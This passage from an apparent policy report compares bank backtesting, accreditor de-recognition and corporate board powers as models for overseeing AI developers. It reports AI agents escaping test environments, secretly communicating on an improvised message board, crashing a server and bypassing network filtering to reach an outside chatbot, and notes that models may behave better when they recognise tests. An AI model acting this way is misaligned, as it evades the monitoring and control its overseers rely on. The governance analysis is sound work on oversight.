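| 10 or more (red zone) | 0.025% | 22.1% | 80.5% |
| 13 or more (desk loses its model) | 0.0002% | 4.0% | 48.2% |

A sound model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine, so among 20 banks with sound models, two would probably have to explain themselves in any given year. A sound model reaches the red zone only about once in 4,000 years, so a bank with ten exceptions can't easily attribute them to bad luck.

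But the red zone also misses most poor models. If a model has a 3% exception rate, large losses occur three times as often as they should, yet the model still avoids the red zone in 78% of years. If supervisors acted only at ten exceptions, they would almost never punish a bank with a sound model, but they would usually leave this poor model in use. If they withdrew permission to use a model after five exceptions, they would catch the poor model 87% of the time, but would reject about one sound model in nine every year.

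No threshold avoids both errors with only 250 observations. The Basel Committee deals with this by making the first sanction mild. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with five exceptions has to hold about 13% more capital, which burdens a bank whose model is sound but lets it keep using the model. The heavier sanctions require stronger evidence. A regulator that could only revoke, as California's attorney general could under the first version of SB 813, would have to choose one threshold and accept whichever error came with it.

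The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but they often cluster because markets tend to have several bad days in a row. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, many banks' losses exceeded their forecasts repeatedly within a few weeks. The rules would have raised these banks' capital requirements just when governments wanted them to keep lending. In June 2020 the EU changed its law so that supervisors could let banks leave out exceptions from 2020 and 2021, provided flaws in the model had not caused them.

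That was probably sensible, since a pandemic isn't evidence that a bank has been careless. It also means the "automatic" trigger depended on political judgement once it threatened most of the industry at once. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if a new attack method defeated every developer's safeguards in one week.

### Which AI measures could trigger a withdrawal?

Backtesting works for banks because they make a precise forecast every day and can check it against the next day's trading. A bank can usually survive an exception. A similar trigger for AI developers would need a measure that produces many results that someone outside the company can check, and whose failures the public can tolerate while the regulator counts them.

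Filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests come fairly close. Suppose a developer claims its filter stops 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A regulator could submit 250 new requests and count how many get through. If the requests were independent, the error rates would be exactly those in the table above.

The regulator could also collect evidence faster than a bank supervisor, who has to wait a year for 250 trading days. It could submit 2,500 requests in an afternoon. A sound filter with a 1% failure rate would let about 25 through, and a poor one with a 3% failure rate would let about 75 through. If the regulator acted at 45 failures, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of punishing the sound filter, and the same would be true of missing the poor one.

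Requests to an AI model are often far from independent. If one trick defeats the filter, a hundred versions of it may too, and the regulator would be counting one weakness a hundred times. The regulator would need to vary its methods and count each weakness once, which would leave it with fewer observations. It would also have to keep the requests secret, since a developer could otherwise train the filter to stop those particular requests.

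The regulator would also have to set the required share of dangerous requests stopped itself. A bank that avoids exceptions by forecasting enormous losses needs much more capital, but a developer might face no penalty for claiming to stop only 90% of dangerous requests.

Some measures suit an automatic trigger much better than others.

| Measure | Results in a year | Can an outsider check the outcome? | Suitable for an automatic trigger? |
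|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get past a filter in a regulator's test | Thousands | Yes, by reading the answers | Yes, if the methods vary enough |
| Test runs in which an AI agent exceeds its permissions | Hundreds or thousands | Yes, with access to the logs | Perhaps, if the agent behaves the same way outside tests |
| Incident reports that arrive after the legal deadline | Probably a few | Yes, once the incident is known | Yes, but it can't detect hidden incidents |
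| Serious incidents in real use | Very few | Often, but sometimes late | No |
| Decisions that a model is below a danger threshold | Several | Rarely | No |

A model may recognise the test runs in the second row as tests and behave better in them than it would elsewhere. Trading results don't have this problem, because a supervisor's counting doesn't change how markets move. A low count in the test runs would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a high count would be of danger, so a regulator could reasonably use the measure to withdraw authority but not to restore it.

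The rate of rare events is hard to measure even when every result is reliable. Suppose a developer claims that its agents break out of a test environment only once in 10,000 runs. A test of 250 runs would produce no break-outs about 98% of the time if the claim were true, and about 93% of the time if the real rate were three times as high. The regulator would need tens of thousands of runs to tell the two rates apart.

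Counting a developer's mistakes is least useful for judging its most important decision, whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a bad developer has a 10% chance of getting each release decision wrong, and a good one has a 1% chance. Over ten decisions, a rule that withdrew authority after one mistake would miss about 35% of the bad developers and punish about 10% of the good ones. A rule that required two mistakes would miss about 74% of the bad ones.

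Those figures also depend on someone eventually finding out which decisions were wrong. If a developer releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and nobody tries, the decision looks correct. If the developer holds back a safe model, nobody may ever learn that it was safe.

Regulators should therefore respond to serious incidents with something closer to the FAA's discretion than to the Basel zones. The Hugging Face break-in was a single event, and a rule that applied only after a fifth incident would have let the developer carry on as before. A regulator with the FAA's powers could have suspended that kind of test the same day, then looked for the cause before deciding whether to withdraw any other powers.

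## What happens when an approved certifier or industry code loses its recognition?

Ending a certifier's recognition affects the organisations that depend on its approval, whereas other manufacturers kept their authority when the FAA took tasks away from Boeing. The United States stopped recognising a college accreditor in 2016, when about 250 colleges and 300,000 students with federal aid depended on it. It restored the accreditor's recognition in 2018 and ended it for good in 2022. Regulators have also ended or refused private arrangements for children's privacy in the United States, video on demand in Britain and online safety in Australia. Those cases caused less disruption, mainly because few companies needed the private body's approval to stay in business.

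### The accreditor that lost recognition twice

American colleges can receive federal student grants and loans only if an accreditor recognised by the Department of Education approves them. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was a private nonprofit that mostly approved for-profit colleges. Two of the chains it accredited, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, became notorious for misleading students about their job prospects.

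ACICS applied to renew its recognition in January 2016. Department of Education staff found that it failed 21 of the criteria for recognition. They said ACICS had let some colleges stay accredited despite having "irrefutable evidence" that their job-placement rates were false or too low, according to the court opinion by Walton (2018) in *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools v. United States Department*.

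The staff recommended ending recognition of ACICS on 15 June, and an independent advisory committee agreed eight days later by ten votes to three. A senior official ended recognition in September, and Education Secretary John King upheld the decision on 12 December, according to Mahaffie's (2016) notice to the colleges, *U.S. Department of Education (ED) Ceases to Recognize Accrediting Council*. King could have given ACICS up to 12 months to comply, but he decided that it would still fail to do so. ACICS protested that since 2010 the staff and committee had recommended more time for 69 of the 70 accreditors found to have failed at least one criterion.

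ACICS sued three days after King's decision. Judge Reggie Walton twice refused to pause the decision, but in March 2018 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully. The department had sent ACICS two sets of questions and given it until May 2016 to answer the second. ACICS delivered about 36,000 pages of documents, but the department decided the case without considering them. Walton required the department to consider the evidence it had asked for, but he did not rule that ACICS deserved recognition. He also rejected ACICS's claim that politicians had improperly influenced the advisory committee.

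By then, Betsy DeVos had become education secretary under President Trump. On 3 April 2018 she restored ACICS's recognition, backdated to December 2016. In November she found that it met all but two of the criteria and gave it 12 months to meet the other two. UPI reported that she criticised King's decision for "circular reasoning" and "a desire to achieve a preordained result".

ACICS still had trouble showing that it could do the job. In February 2020 a newspaper reported that one of its accredited colleges, Reagan National University, appeared to have no students or teachers. The department opened an inquiry, one of four reviews of ACICS then under way. In January 2021 department staff reported 12 failures under seven criteria, including too few resources and poor monitoring of colleges. A senior official ended ACICS's recognition again on 2 June 2021, "effective immediately" (U.S. Department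 of Education, 2021).

The decision to end ACICS's recognition did not take effect immediately. The law firm Cooley's *Implications of Potential Denial of ACICS Recognition by ED* (2016) explains that an appeal to the secretary suspends such a decision. A lawsuit suspends it only if a judge orders it. ACICS appealed in July 2021 and kept its recognition for another 13 months. The deputy secretary, Cindy Marten, rejected the appeal on 19 August 2022, more than six years after the first staff report.

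### What happened to the colleges and students

After King's decision, the colleges had 18 months, until 12 June 2018, to find another accreditor. They could still receive student aid during that time if they signed a new agreement within ten days, accepted closer supervision, and planned how students would finish their courses if the college closed. The U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges* lists these conditions and also required the colleges to keep following ACICS's rules. The department still needed ACICS's standards because it couldn't write replacements. Federal law barred it from setting criteria for accreditors' standards of student achievement.

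The colleges had to apply to a new accreditor within six months and host a visit from it by February 2018, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Dept of Education restores recognition status of college accrediting organization* (2018). If a college missed either deadline, the department could stop aid to its new students. A college therefore couldn't wait 17 months for a court to intervene and then ask for more time.

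The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed 269 colleges as accredited by ACICS. By June 2018, it found, 111 of them had a new accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 had found no replacement. Of those 85, 72 had reached the final stage of review at a new accreditor and were awaiting approval. These three groups leave out 12 of the 269 colleges.

The 85 colleges enrolled almost 111,000 students and had received $772 million in federal aid in one year. Without DeVos's reversal ten weeks before the deadline, they would have lost access to federal aid, and many would probably have closed. The reversal protected students from sudden closures, but it also helped colleges that other accreditors had good reason to reject. One accreditor turned down Virginia College after finding that 31 of its 33 campuses missed minimum standards for graduation or job placement.

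The reprieve was brief for Virginia College's parent company, Education Corporation of America, whose colleges enrolled 45% of the students at the 85. The company was already short of money, and it closed in December 2018, one day after ACICS withdrew its accreditation, according to *School Closures and Student Harms* by the advocacy group Student Defense. Thousands of students had to find another college or abandon their courses.

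The closures are weak evidence of what losing an accreditor does to a college, because many of these colleges might have closed anyway. ITT shut in September 2016, before King's decision, after the department restricted its access to student aid. Colorado Heights University, a nonprofit with just over 500 students, blamed both the action against ACICS and falling enrolment, according to Higher Ed Dive.

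Changing accreditors did not necessarily make a college better either. In *On to the Next*, a study for the think tank Third Way, Robinson and Klebs found that 118 of the 269 had closed or lost federal aid by 2022. Another 52 had moved to a single accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges. It may have judged these colleges more carefully than ACICS had, but nearly 60% of those with enough data gave the typical student no financial return.

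Approval rates varied widely between accreditors. By June 2018, one that specialised in health education had approved 31 of the 34 former ACICS colleges that applied to it, while another had approved 3 of 44. The applicants were different, so these rates don't prove that the first was lenient, but a college looking for quick approval would surely have noticed the difference.

By August 2022, ACICS accredited only 27 colleges with about 3,800 students, according to Ferguson (2022). Those colleges got another 18 months to move to another accreditor. DeVos had restored ACICS's recognition in 2018, but she couldn't make the colleges that had left return. Just after that reversal, higher education researcher Robert Kelchen predicted in *Why ACICS Will Likely Close Soon* (2018) that ACICS would disappear within five years because most of its colleges had left or were leaving.

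The 18 months applied only to student aid, so students at the same college could be treated differently depending on which government office had to accept its accreditation. Kvaal (2022) wrote in *Termination of recognition of the Accrediting Council on Independent Colleges and Schools* that the department would treat a college as accredited for up to 18 months if it signed the new agreement. Kvaal also told states and licensing bodies that an accreditor's loss of recognition was not in itself direct evidence against any of its colleges. But immigration officials immediately stopped treating the colleges as accredited, according to Mondaq's *Loss of educational accrediting agency recognition will impact certain immigration benefits*. This affected foreign science graduates, who needed a degree from an accredited college to extend their permission to work.

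Some students may not have known that their college's accreditor had lost its recognition. In May 2023, nine months after the final decision, Republic Report (2023) found colleges whose websites still named ACICS as their accreditor.

### The children's privacy safe harbor

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) makes many websites and apps get a parent's permission before collecting information from children under 13. A company can comply on its own or join a private programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC treats members of these programmes as complying with the rule, so membership is a "safe harbor" from most enforcement.

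Aristotle International, a technology company, had run one of these programmes since 2012. In early 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The agency found the reply inadequate, and its staff said they would recommend revoking the approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and on 4 August the FTC announced that it had removed the company from the list (Millar and Marshall, 2021). It was the first removal in the two decades since the rule took effect.

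The process took only a few months, partly because Aristotle withdrew before the commissioners had to vote on revocation or defend their evidence in court. This was convenient for both sides, but the public learned less about what Aristotle had missed than it would have from a full decision.

The FTC announced that Aristotle's members had lost their favourable treatment, but they could continue to operate. They still had to follow COPPA, which the FTC could now enforce against them directly, and they could apply to one of the six remaining programmes. The change would have made little difference to a children's game with a good privacy policy, but a game that had relied on Aristotle to overlook its faults risked penalties.

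Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, blamed a "clear conflict of interest" in programmes whose members pay the body that polices them. The six remaining programmes had the same conflict. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to make the programmes publish lists of their members, so parents can at least check whether an app belongs to one.

### Regulators that took over the rules

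Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, ended the role of a private regulator, the Authority for Television On Demand (ATVOD), without accusing it of misconduct. ATVOD began as an industry association. In 2010 Ofcom gave it the job of regulating programmes on video-on-demand services, for example by protecting children from harmful material. Ofcom kept the power to hear appeals and impose penalties. In 2011 it overruled ATVOD on appeal, after ATVOD had tried to regulate the video section of The Sun newspaper's website.

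In October 2015 Ofcom announced that it would take over ATVOD's work from 1 January 2016, because a single regulator for broadcast and on-demand programmes would be more effective. The change took about 11 weeks. On-demand services did not need new approvals, since the legal rules on content stayed the same. Ofcom continued to use co-regulation for advertising on these services, which it left to another private body, the Advertising Standards Authority.

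Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, stopped two industry codes before they took effect. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for dealing with the most harmful online material, and the commissioner registers a code only if it protects the community adequately. If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard instead.

The associations submitted eight codes. In June 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accepted five and asked for changes to a sixth, on search engines, because it didn't deal with generative AI. She refused the other two, which covered messaging services and a broad group of websites, apps and online storage. She objected that they didn't commit email and storage providers to look for known images of child sexual abuse.

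She published draft standards in November 2023. Privacy groups and technology companies argued that the drafts could force providers to weaken encryption, and the final standards, published in June 2024, made clear that providers did not have to. The standards took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after she had refused the codes. They also covered certain high-risk AI image generators and websites that distribute AI models. A company that breaks a standard can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

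Inman Grant never recognized these codes, but her refusal took away the industry's chance to set its own rules on these subjects. The European Commission could do something similar to AI developers by replacing their code of practice. Messaging and storage companies had no code or standard of this kind to follow until the end of 2024. In the meantime, the commissioner could still use her other powers against them, including demanding information about their safety measures.

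### The cases compared

| Case | Was a backstop ready? | Did those relying on it lose their status at once? | Did politics change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACICS, 2016 to 2022 | Partly: other accreditors existed, and the department supervised colleges for up to 18 months | No for student aid, yes for immigration | Probably for about four years, but not in the end |
| Aristotle, 2021 | Yes: the federal privacy rule and the FTC | Yes, but they could continue to operate | No sign of it |
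| ATVOD, 2015 | Yes: Ofcom | No, they moved to Ofcom | No sign of it |
| Australian codes, 2023 | Only the power to write standards, which took almost 19 months to use | They had no status to lose | No sign of it |

Ofcom could replace ATVOD quickly because it already had rules and staff for regulating television. The FTC also had its own rule, but it gave up its private monitor and had to oversee the companies the monitor had covered. The Department of Education had the hardest job because it could judge accreditors but couldn't accredit colleges itself, so hundreds of colleges had to apply to other private accreditors and wait.

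Politics clearly mattered in the ACICS case, though perhaps less than each side claimed. The 2018 reversal began with a real error, which the department could have avoided by reading the documents. A different secretary might then have read them and ended recognition again within months. The department's career staff concluded in a separate 2018 draft report that ACICS failed 57 of 93 criteria, but DeVos did not consider that report in her review. ACICS replied that the draft contained many mistakes. ACICS had also replaced its leaders and tightened its procedures since 2016, so DeVos's decision may not have been purely political.

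In 2021 ACICS in turn complained of "prejudicial politicization", according to Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*. But the reviews that led to its final loss of recognition had begun under DeVos, and officials from both administrations eventually found serious faults in the way it worked. The final decision is therefore hard to dismiss as revenge by the Democrats.

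### A terminated verifier and a model in use

Suppose Congress required large AI developers to keep a licensed verifier, as the draft Great American AI Act would. A verifier approves a developer's model, and hospitals start using it to summarise patients' records. Six months later, the regulator discovers that the verifier invented test results for a different developer and revokes its licence. The hospitals' model may still be safe, but the company that approved it is no longer trusted.

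If a model's approval lapsed the day its verifier lost recognition, as accreditation did for immigration purposes, hospitals using the model would lose it because of work the verifier had done for someone else. If the approval lasted another 18 months, as accreditation did for student aid, the developer might replace the model before anyone checked it. A transition period for AI models should therefore probably last weeks or months.

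The right length also depends on how many verifiers are left. Suppose the terminated verifier had six clients, each with three models in use. If two other verifiers could each check two models at a time, and each check took a month, they would need five months to check all 18. A 30-day limit would force most of these models off the market even if every developer applied on the first day. The regulator could have the verifiers test the models with the most dangerous capabilities first and let the others run longer.

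The regulator could also copy the Department of Education's interim deadlines. The developer might have two weeks to show that a new verifier had accepted the job, and could not add customers or give the model new abilities until the checks were complete. The developer would also need a plan for moving the hospitals to another model if this one failed, much as the colleges had to plan for their students. The old verifier should have to hand over its raw test results so that the new one could repeat the doubtful tests without starting again.

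A developer should get less time if the verifier invented results for the developer's model, because the approval never meant much, even if the developer acted honestly. The regulator could immediately restrict the uses that depended on the missing tests. For instance, if the verifier skipped the cyber tests, the developer could switch off the model's ability to run code while hospitals continued to use it for summaries.

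California's law is closer to the FTC's approach with Aristotle, since a developer whose verifier is terminated can keep its model on the market. This avoids a sudden shutdown, but it also means nobody has to repeat the tests.

A federal law would also need to cover the possibility that a court restores the verifier's licence. When DeVos restored ACICS's recognition, she also removed the June deadline for its colleges to find a new accreditor. Colleges that had failed to find one could carry on as before, and the rest had switched unnecessarily. An AI law could instead keep the deadline for rechecking models even if the verifier wins its appeal, as long as the evidence against its tests still stands. Developers would then have no reason to delay the new tests in the hope that a judge or the next administration would cancel them.

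## Can a developer's own board take authority away from its managers?

A board of directors can take safety decisions away from a developer's managers faster than any regulator can, and without having to prove they did anything wrong. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in a single day in November 2023. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, because employees and investors had sided with him. Any authority a board takes from managers stays inside the company, so the developer still regulates itself.

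### What a board can do in law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and a chief executive has only the authority that the board or the company's own rules provide. The board can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, although the company may then owe that person money under an employment contract.

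A board can also take away part of its managers' authority. It could reserve release decisions for itself, change the danger thresholds in the safety framework, or set up a committee with a veto. For example, it might resolve that no model with Critical cyber capabilities may leave the test environment until three named directors approve in writing. The chief executive would still run the company and decide whether to release less dangerous models.

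A committee's veto usually lasts only as long as the board wants it to. The board majority that created the committee can replace its members or abolish it, and shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors. The veto is more secure if a contract, a special class of shares or an agreement with a government stops the board from cancelling it.

### The duty to oversee

Delaware law also requires directors to oversee the company. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings.

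Whoever sues must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Directors who read worrying test results, discuss them and approve a release anyway are almost certainly safe from such a claim, even if the release ends in disaster, because the duty requires them to pay attention but not to be cautious.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, accusing them of neglecting aircraft safety. They claimed that the board had no committee responsible for it, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that these allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. The two sides settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. This case was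 separate from the FAA's decision to take certification tasks away from the company.

The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. They must usually show that asking the board to sue would be pointless, since the directors would be suing themselves. The families of people killed in the crashes could not use this duty to claim compensation, and neither could someone hurt by an AI model. In 2023 the same court ruled that senior managers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so shareholders could in principle sue a head of safety who hid warnings from the board.

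OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a claim that it had no oversight system would probably fail. A claim that the directors ignored warnings would depend on what they knew before the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, has assembled a timeline. In May, staff noticed that supposedly isolated agents were communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

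It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events. If nobody did, the directors would be harder to sue, although the oversight would have been worse.

### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted assurance that Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware would not oppose the change. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

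Both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance against its public purpose. A director therefore can't cite a delay's effect on the share price as a reason to release a risky model, but could probably still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

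The conditions also protect OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The committee belongs to the foundation, and Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend all of that board's meetings. The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

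The committee's power to stop a model goes beyond the powers it has under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Proposed changes to the framework go to the internal advisory group and then to the chief executive. Managers could therefore loosen a danger threshold, but the committee could still stop a model that passed under the looser threshold.

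The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The table shows what OpenAI must do under the memorandum to change these arrangements.

| Change or event | What OpenAI owes California |
|---|---|
| A change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the foundation's special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California | 21 days' written notice with all material facts; the attorney general may hire experts at the foundation's expense |
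| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| A material amendment to the contract on the committee's approval right | A prompt copy |
| An end to the memorandum | The attorney general's written consent |
| A dispute about the memorandum | Resolution by the San Francisco Superior Court |

Most of these conditions require notice rather than consent. The foundation's board may even decide to give up the special shares that give it control of the company. California would get three weeks' notice of a change of control, but if Bonta objected, he would probably have to persuade a judge to stop it. Both attorneys general expressly relied on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

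The campaign Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but thought the conditions were valuable. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. But the campaign's later review found that the foundation might be too weak to use its powers. In early September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second foundation-only director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers.

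The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". That description leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

The foundation also has money at stake. Its share of the company was about 26%, worth $130 billion, at the time of the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 the share was worth close to $200 billion. If a long delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could otherwise spend on curing diseases, so its directors might sincerely believe that avoiding the delay served humanity.

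OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The campaign wants the company to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which at OpenAI would cost more than $10 billion, while shares worth $2 million are enough in a listed one.

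### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the trust could elect a majority of the board.

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can choose directors who will. They also have a direct say in a few safety decisions, including those based on comparisons with competitors' models.

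A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as the company explained when it announced the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power over the foundation. Anthropic has no known agreement with an attorney general like the one that binds OpenAI. A share listing could bring in new voters with less interest in preserving the trust, depending on the voting rights attached to the shares.

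### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety policies that define dangerous levels of capability, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Much less is public about their boards. Under Google's framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous model go to internal councils, which are management bodies. None of the three companies appears to have publicly given a board committee the power to stop a release, and the committees they promised in the White House accord need not have that power.

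Their founders would also be hard to overrule. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. If Meta's directors took a safety decision away from Zuckerberg, he could vote them off the board at the next election. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on oversight don't directly apply to its board.

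Shareholders without a majority can still win changes by suing. In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholder suit that accused its directors of neglecting antitrust compliance. It agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance. A similar suit over AI safety might lead to a similar committee, but shareholders would probably need a serious failure to base it on, and the suit would take years.

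### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023, including Altman. Four of the others voted to dismiss him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the remaining director, lost his post as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have endangered that deal. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed sides. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

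No court or regulator reversed the decision. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company together without him, and he returned as chief executive. The episode also led to the company's later restructuring, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*.

The 2023 dismissal was an imperfect test of a board's power over safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Stopping one model would also threaten fewer people's jobs and savings than dismissing a popular chief executive, so a committee might succeed in doing so even though the 2023 dismissal failed.

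Kolter's testimony supports this. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. The testimony does not show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the managers would have delayed them anyway.

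In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The sworn evidence of two formal requests weakens that complaint, though it comes from the person whose committee made the requests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

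In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the new version, the company might continue development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the company's existing rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

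The board therefore used its authority to give managers more freedom. The trust had a right to advise on the change but not to block it. Its advice does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported the new policy, opposed it or asked for something in return.

Directors might have had good reasons to approve the change. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful developers continued, the most capable models might come from companies with weaker safeguards. But a pledge to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult, and the board could remove this one at that time even though a disinterested trust chose some of the directors.

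### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, remained on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new precautions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

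The September pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models.

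Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and had fixed the weaknesses that let the agents escape. Three weeks after the restart, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

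The published accounts don't make clear who ordered the pauses or approved the restart. OpenAI's statement about September says "we" decided, which could mean Altman, a group of managers, the committee or the whole board.

It is equally unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Neither account mentions the board or its committee. Under the company's framework, the chief executive would normally make the decision.

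The committee may still have been involved, since its two earlier requests for delays became widely known only because Kolter had to testify. In November OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which doesn't establish that the committee reviewed this one. The committee's role matters because managers would need its agreement to end a pause it had imposed. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and could list the committee's interventions there.

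### What outsiders can make binding

Boards have some advantages over public bodies. They can demand any document the company has, including results for models that the public doesn't know exist. They can meet the same day without holding a hearing. Their authority also covers research and training, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate. After the July break-in, OpenAI's board could have banned that kind of test immediately.

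But directors know only what somebody tells them or what they think to ask about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A part-time committee also could not have responded to September's rogue training run faster than the staff did. A committee is better suited to deciding whether training may restart, since that decision can wait a few days for evidence.

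Directors' independence is a harder problem. Some own shares in the company or run businesses that depend on it, and they may owe their seats to the people they supervise. Directors can also leave rules out of date or let managers do so. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. When it classified Astra as Critical in September 2026, it had not published the update and was still working out the safeguards it had promised to define in advance.

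Outside parties can make a board's promises harder to break, as the agreements with California and Delaware show. OpenAI's directors can't lawfully start considering share prices in safety decisions, and the company can't cancel the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. The FTC's order on Facebook's privacy committee worked similarly.

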